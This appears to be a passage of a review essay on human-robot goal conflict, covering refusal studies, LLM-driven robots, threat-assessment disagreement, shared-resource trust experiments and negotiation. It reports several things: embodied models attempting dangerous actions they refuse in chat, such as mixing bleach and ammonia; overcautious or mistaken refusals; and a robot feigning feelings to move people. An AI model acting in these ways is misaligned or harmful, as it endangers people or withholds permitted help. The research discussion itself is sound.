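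Jackson and colleagues expected people to prefer a refusal whose "face threat", the damage it does to the other person's public image, matches the seriousness of the request. To test this, they showed 58 people videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet.

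Pepper declines either by asking a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or by giving a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Everyone saw all four combinations and rated each on scales from 0 to 100.

| Request | Pepper's answer | Harshness | Liking for Pepper, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | No clear change |
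| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | Fell |
| Wallet | Question | Perhaps not harsh enough | No clear change |
| Wallet | Rebuke | Perhaps about right | No clear change |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is strong only for the second row. Jackson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. The factor is about 89,000 for the judgement that the rebuke was too harsh a reply to the hint. For the other three judgements of harshness it is between 1.4 and 3, which is weak evidence. Since a mild answer to a serious request didn't make Pepper less likeable, the researchers recommend erring on the side of mildness.

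That is sensible advice if the aim is to be liked, but a question is an ambiguous way to refuse. The student could answer "Yes, I'm sure" and reasonably expect the robot to look in the wallet. The participants were also watching someone else be rebuked, and people may react more strongly when they are rebuked themselves.

The robot could avoid the problem by giving in, and people seem to find that more comfortable. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 study of a chat agent based on a language model, people showed less reactance when the agent adapted its stance to theirs than when it held its position (2.09 against 2.75, p = 0.004). Compliments from the agent made no significant difference. Tuning a robot to annoy people as little as possible would probably make it drop its objections, even when they were right.

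### Language models that agree too readily

Briggs and Scheutz wrote their robot's rules by hand, so it can object only to problems they anticipated. A language model is trained on text describing far more ways for a task to go wrong, and could in principle object to any of them in ordinary speech. Three recent studies look at robots driven by such models, but none gives the robot a goal of its own that conflicts with its partner's, and only one has human partners.

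*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, a system that lets a person and a wheeled robot with an arm discuss who should do each step of a household task. In one trial, the robot asked a participant to open a package with scissors. The participant wanted the robot to fetch the scissors and do the cutting as well. The robot offered to fetch them but explained that it couldn't cut, and the participant agreed to open the package on those terms.

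MICoBot decides when to ask for help by comparing how long a step would take the robot with how long it would take the person. The robot's expected time includes time lost to failures. The person's expected time is multiplied by α/p, where α is how much more a person's effort counts than the robot's, and p is the probability that the person will agree to help. A language model estimates p from the tone of the conversation so far.

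Suppose α is 3 (all the figures here are invented), and fetching the scissors takes the person 30 seconds and the robot 150. If p is 0.5, the person's weighted time is 30 × 3 / 0.5 = 180, which is more than the robot's 150, so the robot fetches them. If the person has been cheerful and p is 0.9, the weighted time is 100, and the robot asks the person to go. Willing people therefore get more of the work, which gives everyone else an incentive to complain. People who worked with the table-turning robot similarly learned that holding out could get them their way.

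The person has the final say over who does any step that the robot can do. MICoBot treats the person's requests as constraints on the plan. It drops the latest request only if no division of the work satisfies them all, and the robot then explains what it can't do. If the person refuses a step that only a person can do, the task fails.

Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot run by a language model alone. They finished 78% of tasks with MICoBot and 28% with the language model (p = 0.007). The language model often offered to do things the robot couldn't do and seldom asked for help. Yu and colleagues calculate that it would have finished only 33% of tasks even if the robot's skills had never failed and the person had always helped. MICoBot had learned in simulation how likely the robot was to succeed at each step, so its advantage came partly from these estimates as well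 as from better conversation.

Discussion also raised the share of MICoBot's requests for help that people accepted, from 55% to 86%. Like the compliance figures at the station and the lift, this measure counts persuading someone as a success, and it can't show how often the robot declined a step it could have done itself.

In another trial, MICoBot missed a small disagreement about the order of work. The participant wanted to flatten the tissue paper in a gift box and asked the robot to lift out the toy car. The robot asked for help with the lid. The participant agreed but wanted to fix the paper first, and the robot moved on to the ribbons. The participant gave up and put the lid on. MICoBot works from a fixed sequence of steps, which didn't include lifting the car out again.

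*The Yes-Man Syndrome* is a larger test of the tendency to agree. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed language models images of real scenes and gave them 6,069 instructions that a robot should query or decline, such as handing over a rubber duck that isn't there or putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model queried or declined 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built to plan robot actions, did so for 16.5%. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the models tended to pick one without asking, so the rate across all six was only 2.6%.

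GPT-5.4 models refused less often when they were allowed more reasoning. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to find workarounds, some of which may be better than a refusal. If somebody asks for a wooden block "without touching it", pushing it over with another object seems a fair solution, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

When the prompt included a policy on when to abstain and a few examples, Gemini Robotics abstained on 93.6% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, up from 18.2%. So whoever writes the prompt largely decides how often the robot abstains. These figures don't show whether it abstains at the right times, though, because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstaining, and a robot that declined everything would score 100%.

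A model that objects in conversation may not object when it controls a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the grippers' position. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

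Sometimes the model didn't recognise the object, and sometimes it did but didn't act on that knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of them. The Nao's program is far cruder, but it automatically concludes that walking is unsafe once it has the belief that there is no support ahead. The Nao also checks its sonar when it starts to walk, whereas only 12 of the 214 safety refusals in the study by Sun and colleagues came after the robot had begun the task.

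Some of the objections were doubtful too. One instruction was to "stab the thing that's not the bread", with a doll lying next to the loaf. In 35 of the 69 refusals that came before the robot moved, the reason given was that the doll might be a real baby. A robot with that doubt should stop and ask rather than end the task, since one question or a closer look could settle it.

### Does a robot that can refuse still take direction?

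Klein and colleagues require that teammates be able to redirect one another, and a robot that can say no seems to fail that requirement. The public was also uneasy, and Slate's *When should a robot say no to its human owner?* quotes a British tabloid that called the work at Tufts "terrifying". The worry is reasonable because a robot may refuse when its sensor is wrong, arguing with it takes time in an emergency, and the person who wrote the rules may be far from the person who has to live with them.

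But a robot that accepts every instruction isn't necessarily easier to direct. The plain language model in the study by Yu and colleagues rarely declined an instruction, and its users usually didn't get the packed box or toy car they had asked for. If it had told them it couldn't use the drill, they could have done the drilling themselves.

A robot also cannot obey everybody. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, having computers do so would lead to an enormous mess. If a delivery robot hands its parcel to any passer-by who asks, its owner has lost control of it. The role condition protects the owner's authority by having the robot refuse other people's instructions.

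A stated reason also helps the person decide what to do next. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, retells an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot called Speedy, caught between an order to fetch selenium and a danger near the deposit, only recites Gilbert and Sullivan. In the paper's version, Speedy radios back that it can't collect the selenium from that deposit and explains why. The crew can then choose another deposit or insist on this one, whereas in the original they didn't have the information to do either sensibly.

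The robot's explanation is useful only if it gives the real reason for refusing and the person can do something about it. "I cannot do that" fails on both counts if the robot is able to act but its rules forbid it. The person also needs to be able to overrule a mistaken refusal and to stop the robot without an argument. Refusing to start a task usually leaves things as they were, but refusing to stop doesn't, so an instruction to stop shouldn't have to meet the five conditions.

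The harder problem is that anyone who can revise a robot's refusal can do so with a false assurance. The Nao accepts "I will catch you" whether or not the speaker means it. That may be acceptable when the speaker owns the robot and only the robot can get hurt. It would be a bad way to settle the wallet request, because the student could say "she won't mind" while the person who bears the loss is absent. Briggs and Scheutz already reserve some goals for administrators, and a designer could reserve some exceptions in the same way, so that nobody can waive a rule that protects someone else.

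In *When Robots Say No: The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) used reinforcement learning, rather than a language model, to train simulated robots to comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Training methods that guard against unsafe compliance also made the robots more likely to be overly cautious. When people rated responses to short scenarios, such as an order to lift an overloaded crate, they found refusals that offered a safer alternative the safest and most trustworthy. The orders in those scenarios really were unsafe, though, and people would presumably rate a refusal to lift an ordinary crate less favorably.

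Researchers could test whether refusals leave people in charge by giving participants a robot whose objections are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, then measuring how often and how quickly they get the outcome they should want. One group's robot would always obey, another's would refuse without giving a reason, and a third's would give a reason and accept an override. Some instructions should interrupt a job the robot is doing for someone else, so that it has to object that the other job comes first. None of these studies tested that kind of objection with people.

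## When a person and a robot disagree about a threat

Partners who want the same thing can still disagree about what is happening. In one scene from a simulation by the psychologist Gerald Matthews and his group, a soldier scouting ahead of a convoy sees seven people near a bus stop, in front of some offices. Nothing looks wrong to her, but her robot reports a threat because its sensors have picked up agitated speech that she can't hear.

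By the rough test, this is not a goal conflict, because both want the convoy to get through safely and would agree if they knew what the people at the bus stop were planning. But a dispute about facts can turn into a dispute about who should be in charge. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose in *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise* (2026) that whether this happens depends on the person's mental model of the robot, her working idea of what it is and how it operates. They set out the theory at greater length in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (2026).

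### A faulty tool or a difficult colleague

If the soldier sees the robot as an advanced tool, her questions are technical. She may wonder how good the microphone is and how much weight to give agitated speech. More evidence can answer these questions, and she will be willing to compromise if she trusts the robot's performance.

If she sees the robot as a teammate with its own beliefs and intentions, she may also wonder why it is contradicting her, and whether it thinks she is careless or wants to run the patrol itself. To compromise, she then needs relationship trust, the belief that the robot is sincere and means well by her and the team. According to the longer paper, she must also still trust its performance. That makes sense, because a well-meaning robot with a bad microphone can still be wrong about a threat.

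The theory draws on research on human teams, where people clash over how to do a task, who does which job, who ranks above whom, and personal dislikes. When a colleague questions someone's analysis, it can easily seem like a personal attack. Matthews and colleagues expect the same to happen with robots, for example when a robot assigns an expert to clean up after it.

They also link each mental model to a way of reasoning. Someone checking an email for fraud can count warning signs, such as spelling errors and a forged address, and estimate a probability. A parole board is more likely to compare stories about a prisoner's future, such as one where he finds work and lives with his family and one where he goes back to his old friends. Two people who weight the warning signs differently can agree on a probability between their estimates, but there is no useful midpoint between two stories. The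 people at the bus stop are either preparing an attack or arguing about a late bus, so the partners have to find out which story the evidence supports.

Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that the link is loose. Intelligence analysts compare rival stories quite dispassionately, and some people take offence at a technical correction. Allowing for these exceptions is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

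### Where two judgements part

For technical disagreements, the group uses the lens model, which originated with the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A judge can't observe a threat directly and must infer it from cues, such as a man's posture. The model estimates how much weight each judge gives to each cue and compares this with how strongly the cue actually indicates a threat. It can also compare two judges of the same scenes, who may disagree because they weight the cues differently or because one applies the same weights inconsistently.

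Suppose the soldier and the robot rate people by posture and heart rate. The two cues are uncorrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The soldier gives posture a weight of 0.7 and heart rate 0.3, while the robot does the reverse. Their ratings can have opposite signs only when the cues do. If both cues are +1, both ratings are 1. If posture is +1 and heart rate is −1, the soldier's rating is 0.4 and the robot's is −0.4.

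The match between their weights, G, is the correlation between the ratings that the two sets of weights would produce:

G = (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42 / 0.58 ≈ 0.72

A judge's consistency, R, is the correlation between the ratings the judge actually gives and the ones the judge's weights predict. The correlation between the two partners' actual ratings is then

r = G R₁ R₂ + C √(1 − R₁²) √(1 − R₂²)

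where C is the correlation between the parts of their ratings that the weights don't explain. If the soldier's consistency is 0.8 and the robot's is 1, the weights explain everything about the robot's ratings, so the second term is zero and r is 0.72 × 0.8 × 1, or about 0.58.

| | Same weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier fully consistent | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Soldier's consistency 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

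Even when the soldier and the robot have identical weights, the correlation is only 0.8, so they will sometimes clash without holding different views. The soldier may take such a clash as a challenge to her authority when it comes from her own inconsistency.

The two sources of disagreement need different remedies. Showing the partners each other's weights, which researchers call cognitive feedback, can help them reconsider those weights. It does little for a tired soldier who has good weights but applies them inconsistently. A checklist or a second look would probably help her more.

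Matthews and colleagues mention averaging the partners' weights as a possible compromise, which here would give each cue a weight of 0.5. If equal weights are best, averaging raises both partners' match with them from 0.93 to 1. If the robot's weights are best, averaging raises the soldier's match with them from 0.72 to 0.93 but lowers the robot's from 1 to 0.93. Averaging is fair to both partners, but if one of them already has the best weights, using those weights is better. The partners therefore need feedback on actual threats before they settle on averaging.

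The soldier's ratings can also seem inconsistent because she notices something the model leaves out. If she sees somebody pass a bag through a car window, for example, a model that includes only posture and heart rate will treat her higher rating as random error. Showing her the same scene twice would help to distinguish a real cue from random error, because she should react to a real cue both times.

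The group used the lens model in an experiment in which participants judged whether a figure was a threat. They relied on cues they could see and cues reported by a partner, either an AI called SentinelAI or a human called Morgan. The researchers had fixed how strongly each cue indicated a threat and trained participants to tell strong cues from weak ones. Participants weighted the cues fairly sensibly, but gave some, including aggression, too little weight when a partner reported them. This may reflect a general preference for seeing things for oneself rather than an attitude towards robots.

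### What the threat experiments show

That experiment supports the technical half of the theory, at least in showing that people combine a partner's evidence with their own by a kind of weighting. The evidence for two mental models is more mixed.

In 2019 Matthews and colleagues wrote 20 short military and security scenarios in which a robot assesses a threat. In half of them the robot takes physical measurements, such as detecting traces of explosives, and in the other half it reads people, such as by spotting aggression in a face. People's ratings of their trust in the robot fell into two related but distinct groups, one for each kind of analysis. Matthews and colleagues take this as a sign that people think of the robot as a tool when it takes measurements and as a teammate when it reads people. But someone who regards every robot as a tool could also trust a chemical detector more than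 a face reader, because reading faces is harder.

The questionnaire has weaknesses too. George Mason University's *Robot Threat Assessment (RoTA) Scale* (2025), an entry in a database that checks how researchers developed their scales, rates it at 38%. It failed checks including whether the final items capture what the scale is meant to measure and whether the researchers had at least ten people per item at the start.

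In the bus stop simulation, which followed in 2022, 118 students assessed 24 street scenes with a robot that justified its verdicts by citing either physical evidence or signs of emotion and intent. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust averaged about 4 when the robot's verdict fitted what they could see and about 2.5 when it didn't. That drop is reasonable, and the students still didn't dismiss the robot. Overall, the kind of evidence it cited made no significant difference.

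The kind of evidence the robot used did affect which students trusted it more. Students who had expressed confidence in people-reading robots on the questionnaire trusted this robot more if it read people (a correlation of 0.42), but not if it relied on physical evidence (−0.10), which fits the theory. However, confidence in robots that take physical measurements showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.45 if the robot read people and 0.11 if it relied on physical evidence. The researchers had predicted the reverse.

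The results may be unclear partly because the robot's messages barely changed how students saw it. Students rated how far the robot was making psychological judgements, and those who met the people-reading robot gave an average of 3.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the others. If both groups had much the same mental model of the robot, comparing them can't reveal much about either model. The students also never had to agree on a verdict with the robot, so the experiment measured trust during a disagreement but did not test compromise.

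In a 2024 experiment, a robot contradicted participants in most scenes, and they then had to make a final assessment of the threat. Some could question the robot in a scripted dialogue and hear its justification. Others could also listen to its "inner speech", a spoken account of how it reached its verdict. In the comparison groups, the robot gave either a single message about how it worked or a statement that it meant well.

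The researchers expected dialogue and inner speech to increase trust and compromise, but both made the collaboration worse. Matthews and colleagues describe this result in their 2026 review but don't say how large the effect was. They suggest that the talking robot seemed like an obstructive teammate, whereas participants in the comparison groups could attribute a disagreement to a fallible machine working in a confusing place.

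This is the most interesting evidence for the theory, but Matthews and colleagues came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and more ordinary explanations would also fit. Participants who heard the robot's reasoning in detail may have found it weak and rejected its advice on purely technical grounds. They may also have grown tired of arguing with a robot that nearly always disagreed with them.

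The theory's causal model predicts that an AI capable of dialogue will gain relationship trust, but here dialogue seems to have reduced trust in the robot. Matthews and colleagues can account for this because their theory also allows for people who see the robot as a teammate and dislike it. But unless researchers measure each person's mental model and attitude before the disagreement starts, the theory can explain either a gain or a loss of trust. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary and note that no standard scale yet separates the two kinds of trust.

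Other studies they cite make the personal side of the theory more plausible. A meta-analysis of cooperation between people found that trust matters more when self-interest conflicts with the group's interests. In an air traffic control simulation, people were more willing to accept advice from agents that were more humanlike and lower in rank. If that holds for threat assessment, the 2024 robot may have erred by sounding like a superior.

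### Should a robot be a teammate at all?

If talking like a colleague can make a robot less persuasive, designers might do better to make it a good instrument. In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them from their teams. They wanted researchers to look for other ways to organise people and robots.

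Under the Basic Compact, each party should relax some of its own goals. A person who gives up her preferred route loses something and may fairly expect a favour in return. A robot loses nothing when its program drops a goal, although its owner might, so the robot hasn't earned a favour and shouldn't seek one by presenting the concession as a sacrifice.

One answer is that teamwork depends on what a partner does. Klein and colleagues' requirements, such as being predictable and open to redirection, can be met without a self. The tray-carrying arm with a soft goal yields when its partner pulls firmly, which helps the partner whether or not the arm minds. This answers the objection about coordination, but a concession can justify one in return only if somebody gives something up by making it.

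The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects on different grounds. According to Matthews and colleagues, he argues that designers can try to emulate people or build useful applications, and that a tool is often the better metaphor for products that should remain under human control. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, says in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* that he thinks it is a mistake to call AI a partner, because working with people involves considering their feelings, while only the answers matter with AI.

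People who take this side think a robot's priorities belong in settings that its user can inspect and change. The soldier could then raise the threshold for an alarm instead of having to talk the robot out of it. Using settings also keeps it clear that a person chose the threshold and is responsible for it, so if the convoy's commander chose it, the soldier's disagreement is with the commander.

That is attractive until the commander cannot be reached. The robot then has to tell its human teammate whose threshold it is using, why it is set there, and how far she may move it. This covers much of what Klein and colleagues ask of a machine that negotiates. Without this information, she may ignore the robot and rely on her own judgement, as Matthews and colleagues say operators of automation commonly do in a conflict, and so lose its help when it is right.

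Tufts University's *Learning from human-robot conflict* raises concerns about a similar deadlock, in which many conflicts end in coercion, with the robot forcing its choice on the person or the person switching the robot off. The paper calls for designers to build in ways to compromise, and suggests that some low-level conflict can even strengthen the relationship. But participants in the 2024 experiment had plenty of conflict and the chance to discuss it didn't help, which is a reason not to take this view too far.

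Designers can't fully control how people think of a robot. Matthews and colleagues cite a study of more than 200,000 conversations with language models, in which people drifted from machine-oriented to human-oriented language without being asked to. Etzioni may be right that the machine has no feelings to consider, but its user may still take its answers personally. Thinking of the robot as a teammate also carries the opposite risk, because someone who likes it too much may accept whatever it tells her.

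Researchers still debate whether AI should be more like a tool or a teammate. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) collects essays on the question, with Gary Klein among the contributors. *What's in a Name?* (2026) opens with the complaint that the term "teammate" has spread faster than the evidence for it. It examines how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect acceptance, and distinguishes between two qualities people may see in an AI, agency and conscious experience.

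Goal negotiation seems to require only agency, meaning that a robot can represent its goals, give reasons and change its plans. It doesn't have to claim feelings the way the cleaning robot did when it called itself a poor robot to get people to move. At the bus stop, the robot could tell the soldier how much weight it gives to agitated speech, ask what she can see, and propose that the convoy wait a minute while she looks again. She could consider this without believing that a refusal would hurt the robot.

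## Sharing scarce resources with an automated partner

The soldier and her robot were on the same patrol. Other partners have separate jobs and interact only because they need the same scarce resource. Either can help the other or take advantage of the other's help, and when they next meet, the person will remember which happened.

Erin Chiou studied this kind of partnership with her supervisor John Lee, who co-wrote Lee and See's 2004 review of trust. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) describes experiments in which people shared hospital staff with an automated partner. The partner was software, not a robot, and participants interacted with it only through numbers, colours and messages on a laptop screen.

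### Two hospitals and too few nurses

Each participant assigned patients and staff to rooms in one hospital while the software ran the hospital next door. Each hospital started with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse for 60 seconds, along with either a doctor or a surgeon. A waiting room held up to six patients, and the hospital turned away anyone who arrived when it was full.

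Each eight-minute round had five 96-second intervals. Five patients arrived in a medium interval, eight in a busy one and two in a quiet one. Three nurses could treat about five patients per interval, so a hospital fell behind in a busy interval unless it borrowed staff. In a quiet interval, at least one nurse usually had nothing to do. The software's hospital was always busy when the participant's was quiet, and vice versa, so both could do better if each lent staff when it was quiet and borrowed when it was busy.

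Participants didn't have to help the neighbouring hospital. Their instructions were to treat as many patients as possible, and anyone who asked whether that included helping the neighbour was told it was up to them. After each round, a chart showed the total number of patients the two hospitals had treated.

Chiou wrote two versions of the software. When a participant asked for staff that the software had available, its chance of agreeing depended on its own waiting room:

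| Patients waiting next door | Cooperative version agrees | Less cooperative version agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3–4 | 75% | 25% |
| 5–6 | 50% | 0% |

The cooperative version also checked whether the participant had the right kind of staff before asking for them, while the other version asked whenever it was short. The difference mattered because each request covered the participant's controls until she answered it.

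### Did people return the favour?

Seventy-two people took part in the first two experiments. Half started with their quiet period and half with their busy period. Everyone played two rounds with each version of the software.

In the group that started quietly, participants granted 36% of the cooperative version's requests and 23% of the less cooperative version's, counting only requests for staff they had. The cooperative version granted 54% of participants' requests, and the less cooperative version granted 28%. In both groups, the two hospitals together treated more patients with the cooperative version, though Chiou describes the difference in the first group as small. In that group, the software's hospital treated more patients with the less cooperative version, but the participants' hospital treated fewer, and its loss was larger than the other hospital's gain.

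People lent more staff to the cooperative version of the partner than to the less cooperative version, but fewer than it lent them. In the group that started quietly, they gave the cooperative version about 19% fewer staff than it gave them and the less cooperative version about 10% more, though a partner that gives very little is easier to match.

Some of the extra lending may not have come from goodwill. A participant who has just borrowed two nurses has more nurses to lend, and a neighbour that makes requests at convenient moments will have more of them granted. The two versions differed in how much they lent and how considerately they asked, so the experiments can't separate the effects. Chiou acknowledges that each side's choices depended on the other's, which makes the results hard to interpret.

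Participants who started with the busy period tended to ask for help too late. Their requests peaked towards its end, when patients had already piled up. Chiou attributes this to people's attention narrowing under sudden pressure. They still cooperated when the software asked them for staff, so they seem to have forgotten about their neighbour more than been unwilling to work with it.

That led to a third experiment, with 50 new participants, in which neither side could ask for staff, only give them away. The cooperative version gave a participant the kind of staff she had run out of, while the other gave her whatever it had spare. The total number of patients treated was almost the same with both versions (p = 0.81). Participants gave the less cooperative version 13–18% more staff than they got from it, compared with 5–6% more for the cooperative one. But they couldn't immediately use many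 of the staff the less cooperative version gave them, and returning staff they didn't need is weak evidence of gratitude.

Chiou concludes that unprompted giving moved more staff between the hospitals than requests did and raised the number of patients treated. The comparison is weak because the third experiment also had a new interface and faster software, and faster software could let the neighbouring hospital treat more patients under either rule. The new software waited 4 seconds before making a decision, whereas the earlier software took 8 seconds to assign a patient or a member of staff.

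None of the experiments measured how much participants trusted the software. Chiou treats lending a nurse as a sign of trust, since the lender risks not getting the nurse back. But lending is closer to reliance than to trust, and people can lend a nurse simply because she is idle. In the third experiment, participants also filled out a questionnaire about how readily they trust in general, but their answers explained little of what they did.

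People may also act more trusting than they feel. Zonca and Sciutti (2021), in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, describe an experiment in which people and a humanoid robot called iCub made perceptual judgements and signalled how much they trusted each other's judgements. When the robot showed high trust in them, people took this as a sign that it was incompetent and stopped learning from it. But if they expected to work with it again, they were unwilling to reveal their distrust.

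### A process of trusting

In 2021 Chiou and John Lee argued that designers should support a process of trusting, through automation that responds to people, rather than try to maximise trust or even calibrate it. Most research on trust in automation tries to calibrate trust so that people rely on a machine appropriately. In their view this was the wrong goal, because it suits a supervisor watching over a machine, whereas partners who depend on each other can also change what the other does. This is a striking change of emphasis for Lee, whose earlier review did much to make calibration the goal.

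Their account has four concepts, and the hospitals can illustrate each of them.

The *situation* is what each partner can decide and what it stands to gain or lose. A nurse is worth much more to a busy hospital than to a quiet one, so sharing is worthwhile. The situation also includes the rules. A hospital that grants a neighbour's request is only responding, whereas one that sends a nurse unprompted takes a risk with no promise of a return.

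*Semiotics* concerns the signs that partners give each other and how they interpret them. Participants saw only a green, yellow or red light for the neighbour's waiting room. The software always worded its refusals the same way, but a refusal looks like need when the light is red and selfishness when it is green. When the light was green, the cooperative version never refused to share available staff, while the other version refused half the time.

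Among participants who started with a busy period, the less cooperative version of the automated partner lowered the joint result more if they met it first. It may have left a lasting bad impression, but those participants were also still new to the game then.

*Strategy* is how a partner behaves over repeated encounters. Chiou borrows three strategies from research on emergency departments: hoarding staff, ignoring the neighbour, and pooling what both have. Participants under pressure drifted into ignoring the neighbour. The software couldn't change its strategy. Its chance of lending depended on its own waiting room, not on how the participant had treated it, so someone who refused every request would still have faced the percentages in the table.

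The experiments compared a generous partner with a less generous one. The cooperative version took the participant's stock of staff into account, but neither version learned anything about her. This limits how far the experiments support the later argument.

A later paper defines the missing quality, responsivity, as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee propose five working criteria. The machine should have what it needs for the task and report when it doesn't, anticipate its partner's needs, make the division of work clear, and track changes around it. It should also put shared goals first, even when its partner's goals conflict with them. By the last criterion, a responsive neighbour would sometimes refuse the participant a nurse because the nurse could treat more patients where she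 was. Chiou and Jessica Lee say there is no established measure of responsivity yet, and they are developing one.

### Does responsiveness replace calibration?

Calibrated trust has to match what a partner will do, and what a responsive partner does depends partly on how the person treats it.

Suppose the neighbour lends a nurse nine times out of ten to people who have helped it, and three times out of ten to people who haven't. One participant expects little, so she refuses to lend and gets a nurse three times out of ten, as she expected. Another expects a lot, lends freely and gets a nurse nine times out of ten. Both have accurate expectations, but the second pair of hospitals will treat more patients. A designer who checked only for calibration would miss this difference, which is a good reason to check how many patients are treated as well.

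But the first participant is right only about what the neighbour will do if she keeps refusing to help it. She would greatly underestimate how much it would help her in return if she helped it first. Her trust is based only on how it responds to refusal, and that won't change until she lends it a nurse and sees what it does.

Responsiveness therefore seems to supply information that calibration needs, rather than replace it. A person's trust in a responsive partner has to match how it would respond to each way she might treat it, which she learns by trying them. Chiou and Lee are right that a single trust score taken at one moment misses this. Still, lending one's last nurse to a neighbour that won't return the favour is a serious mistake, ordinarily called overtrust.

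She also needs to know why the partner responds as it does. A program could return every small favour to keep nurses coming, then refuse to lend any in a crisis. Zonca and Sciutti ask whether reciprocity can arise at all with a machine whose goals people don't know. Between people, they argue, reciprocity depends on common knowledge of what each could gain by cheating now and what both gain by cooperating in the long run, and few people know either of these things about a robot.

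### Just enough trust

A rescue team that meets an unfamiliar robot at a disaster site has little time to build trust in it. In *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) suggest that such a team needs only enough trust to proceed with the task. They divide trust into estimates of a teammate's capability, predictability and integrity, and the necessary combination of these must reach a threshold.

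In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) add that the trust threshold changes during a mission. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it search a building, but not enough to let it decide whether to abandon the search and help a civilian get out. The team can try to raise trust, for instance by repairing damage from an earlier mistake. If the robot has become a poor match for the task, the team should lower its trust instead. The team can also reduce the amount of trust the task requires by giving a person more control of the robot.

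The last option is especially useful when goals conflict, because nobody has to change their mind. If a person steers the robot whenever its priorities might differ from the team's, she needs to trust its motors and brakes but not its judgement. However, someone needs the time and a working connection to take over, and the hospital scheduler couldn't have run both hospitals during a rush. Hunt and colleagues describe two ways to settle a conflict of values: teammates negotiate, or a higher authority decides. They doubt that programmers can turn social values into rules for a robot, so they leave those judgements to people. Webb and Hunt's framework is an outline, and nobody has yet tested all of it on a mission.

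A team may trust a robot enough to proceed even when the robot doesn't deserve it. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, March 2026) gives an extreme example, from simulated teams of two to ten people and robots with no human participants. Trust was highest (73.2) in the scenario with an unreliable robot, which also had the lowest task success rate (33.4%). The most productive scenario had the lowest trust (38.2). A manager who required a trust score of at least 60 would have approved the least successful team and stopped the most productive one.

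These numbers describe how the model behaves and are weak evidence about people. The simulation matched its benchmarks from studies of real people in only four of eight categories, and it failed to reproduce the usual finding that failures reduce trust more than successes increase it. Kalluri also describes the main benchmark inconsistently, as a review of 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. Still, the example shows why a threshold needs a second check. A team that followed Webb and Hunt's advice to lower trust in a poorly suited robot would catch the problem, but it would first have to know how much trust the robot deserves, which is the question of calibration.

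### Trading across priorities

The hospital schedulers could lend or refuse, but they couldn't propose a deal, such as two nurses now for a surgeon later. Partners who can make explicit offers may find agreements that suit both better than an equal split.

Suppose a person and a robot have to divide two items. The person values them at 8 and 2, and the robot at 3 and 7.

| | Worth to the person | Worth to the robot |
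|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both items | 5 | 5 |
| The person gets the first item, the robot the second | 8 | 7 |
| The robot gets the first item, the person the second | 2 | 3 |

Partners with different priorities can both do better by trading than by splitting each item in half. The gain comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If both valued one item at 8 and the other at 2, splitting each item in half would give them 5 each, and no trade could leave both better off. Giving each partner one item would leave one with 8 and the other with 2. Hospitals with opposite busy periods make the same kind of trade over time when they lend each other nurses. To find such trades, partners have to know what matters to each other.

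Reyhan Aydoğan's group studies how people bargain with a physical robot. Its work includes *Let's Negotiate with Jennifer! Towards a Speech-Based Human-Robot Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Keskin and Çakan, 2021) and has continued with several kinds of robot. In the most recent experiment, described in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined winning a holiday that they had to take with a stranger who had also won it. They bargained over the holiday with Nao, a small humanoid robot.

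The participant and the robot had to agree on a holiday's destination, accommodation, events and season, with four options for each, which makes 256 possible holidays. Before they started, the participant ranked the issues and the options. Her most important issue counted for 48% of her score, followed by 32%, 16% and 4%. The program gave the robot its own preferences, and neither side had access to the other's. The participant made the first offer aloud. The robot could accept it or make a counter-offer, and they took turns until they agreed or ten minutes ran out. Without an agreement, both scored zero.

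The researchers judged each deal by how close it came to the Nash solution, the agreement with the highest product of the two sides' scores. In the two-item example, halving gives a product of 25 and trading gives 56. In the holiday task, the Nash solution gave each side 0.80 out of 1.

### How the robot decides what to offer

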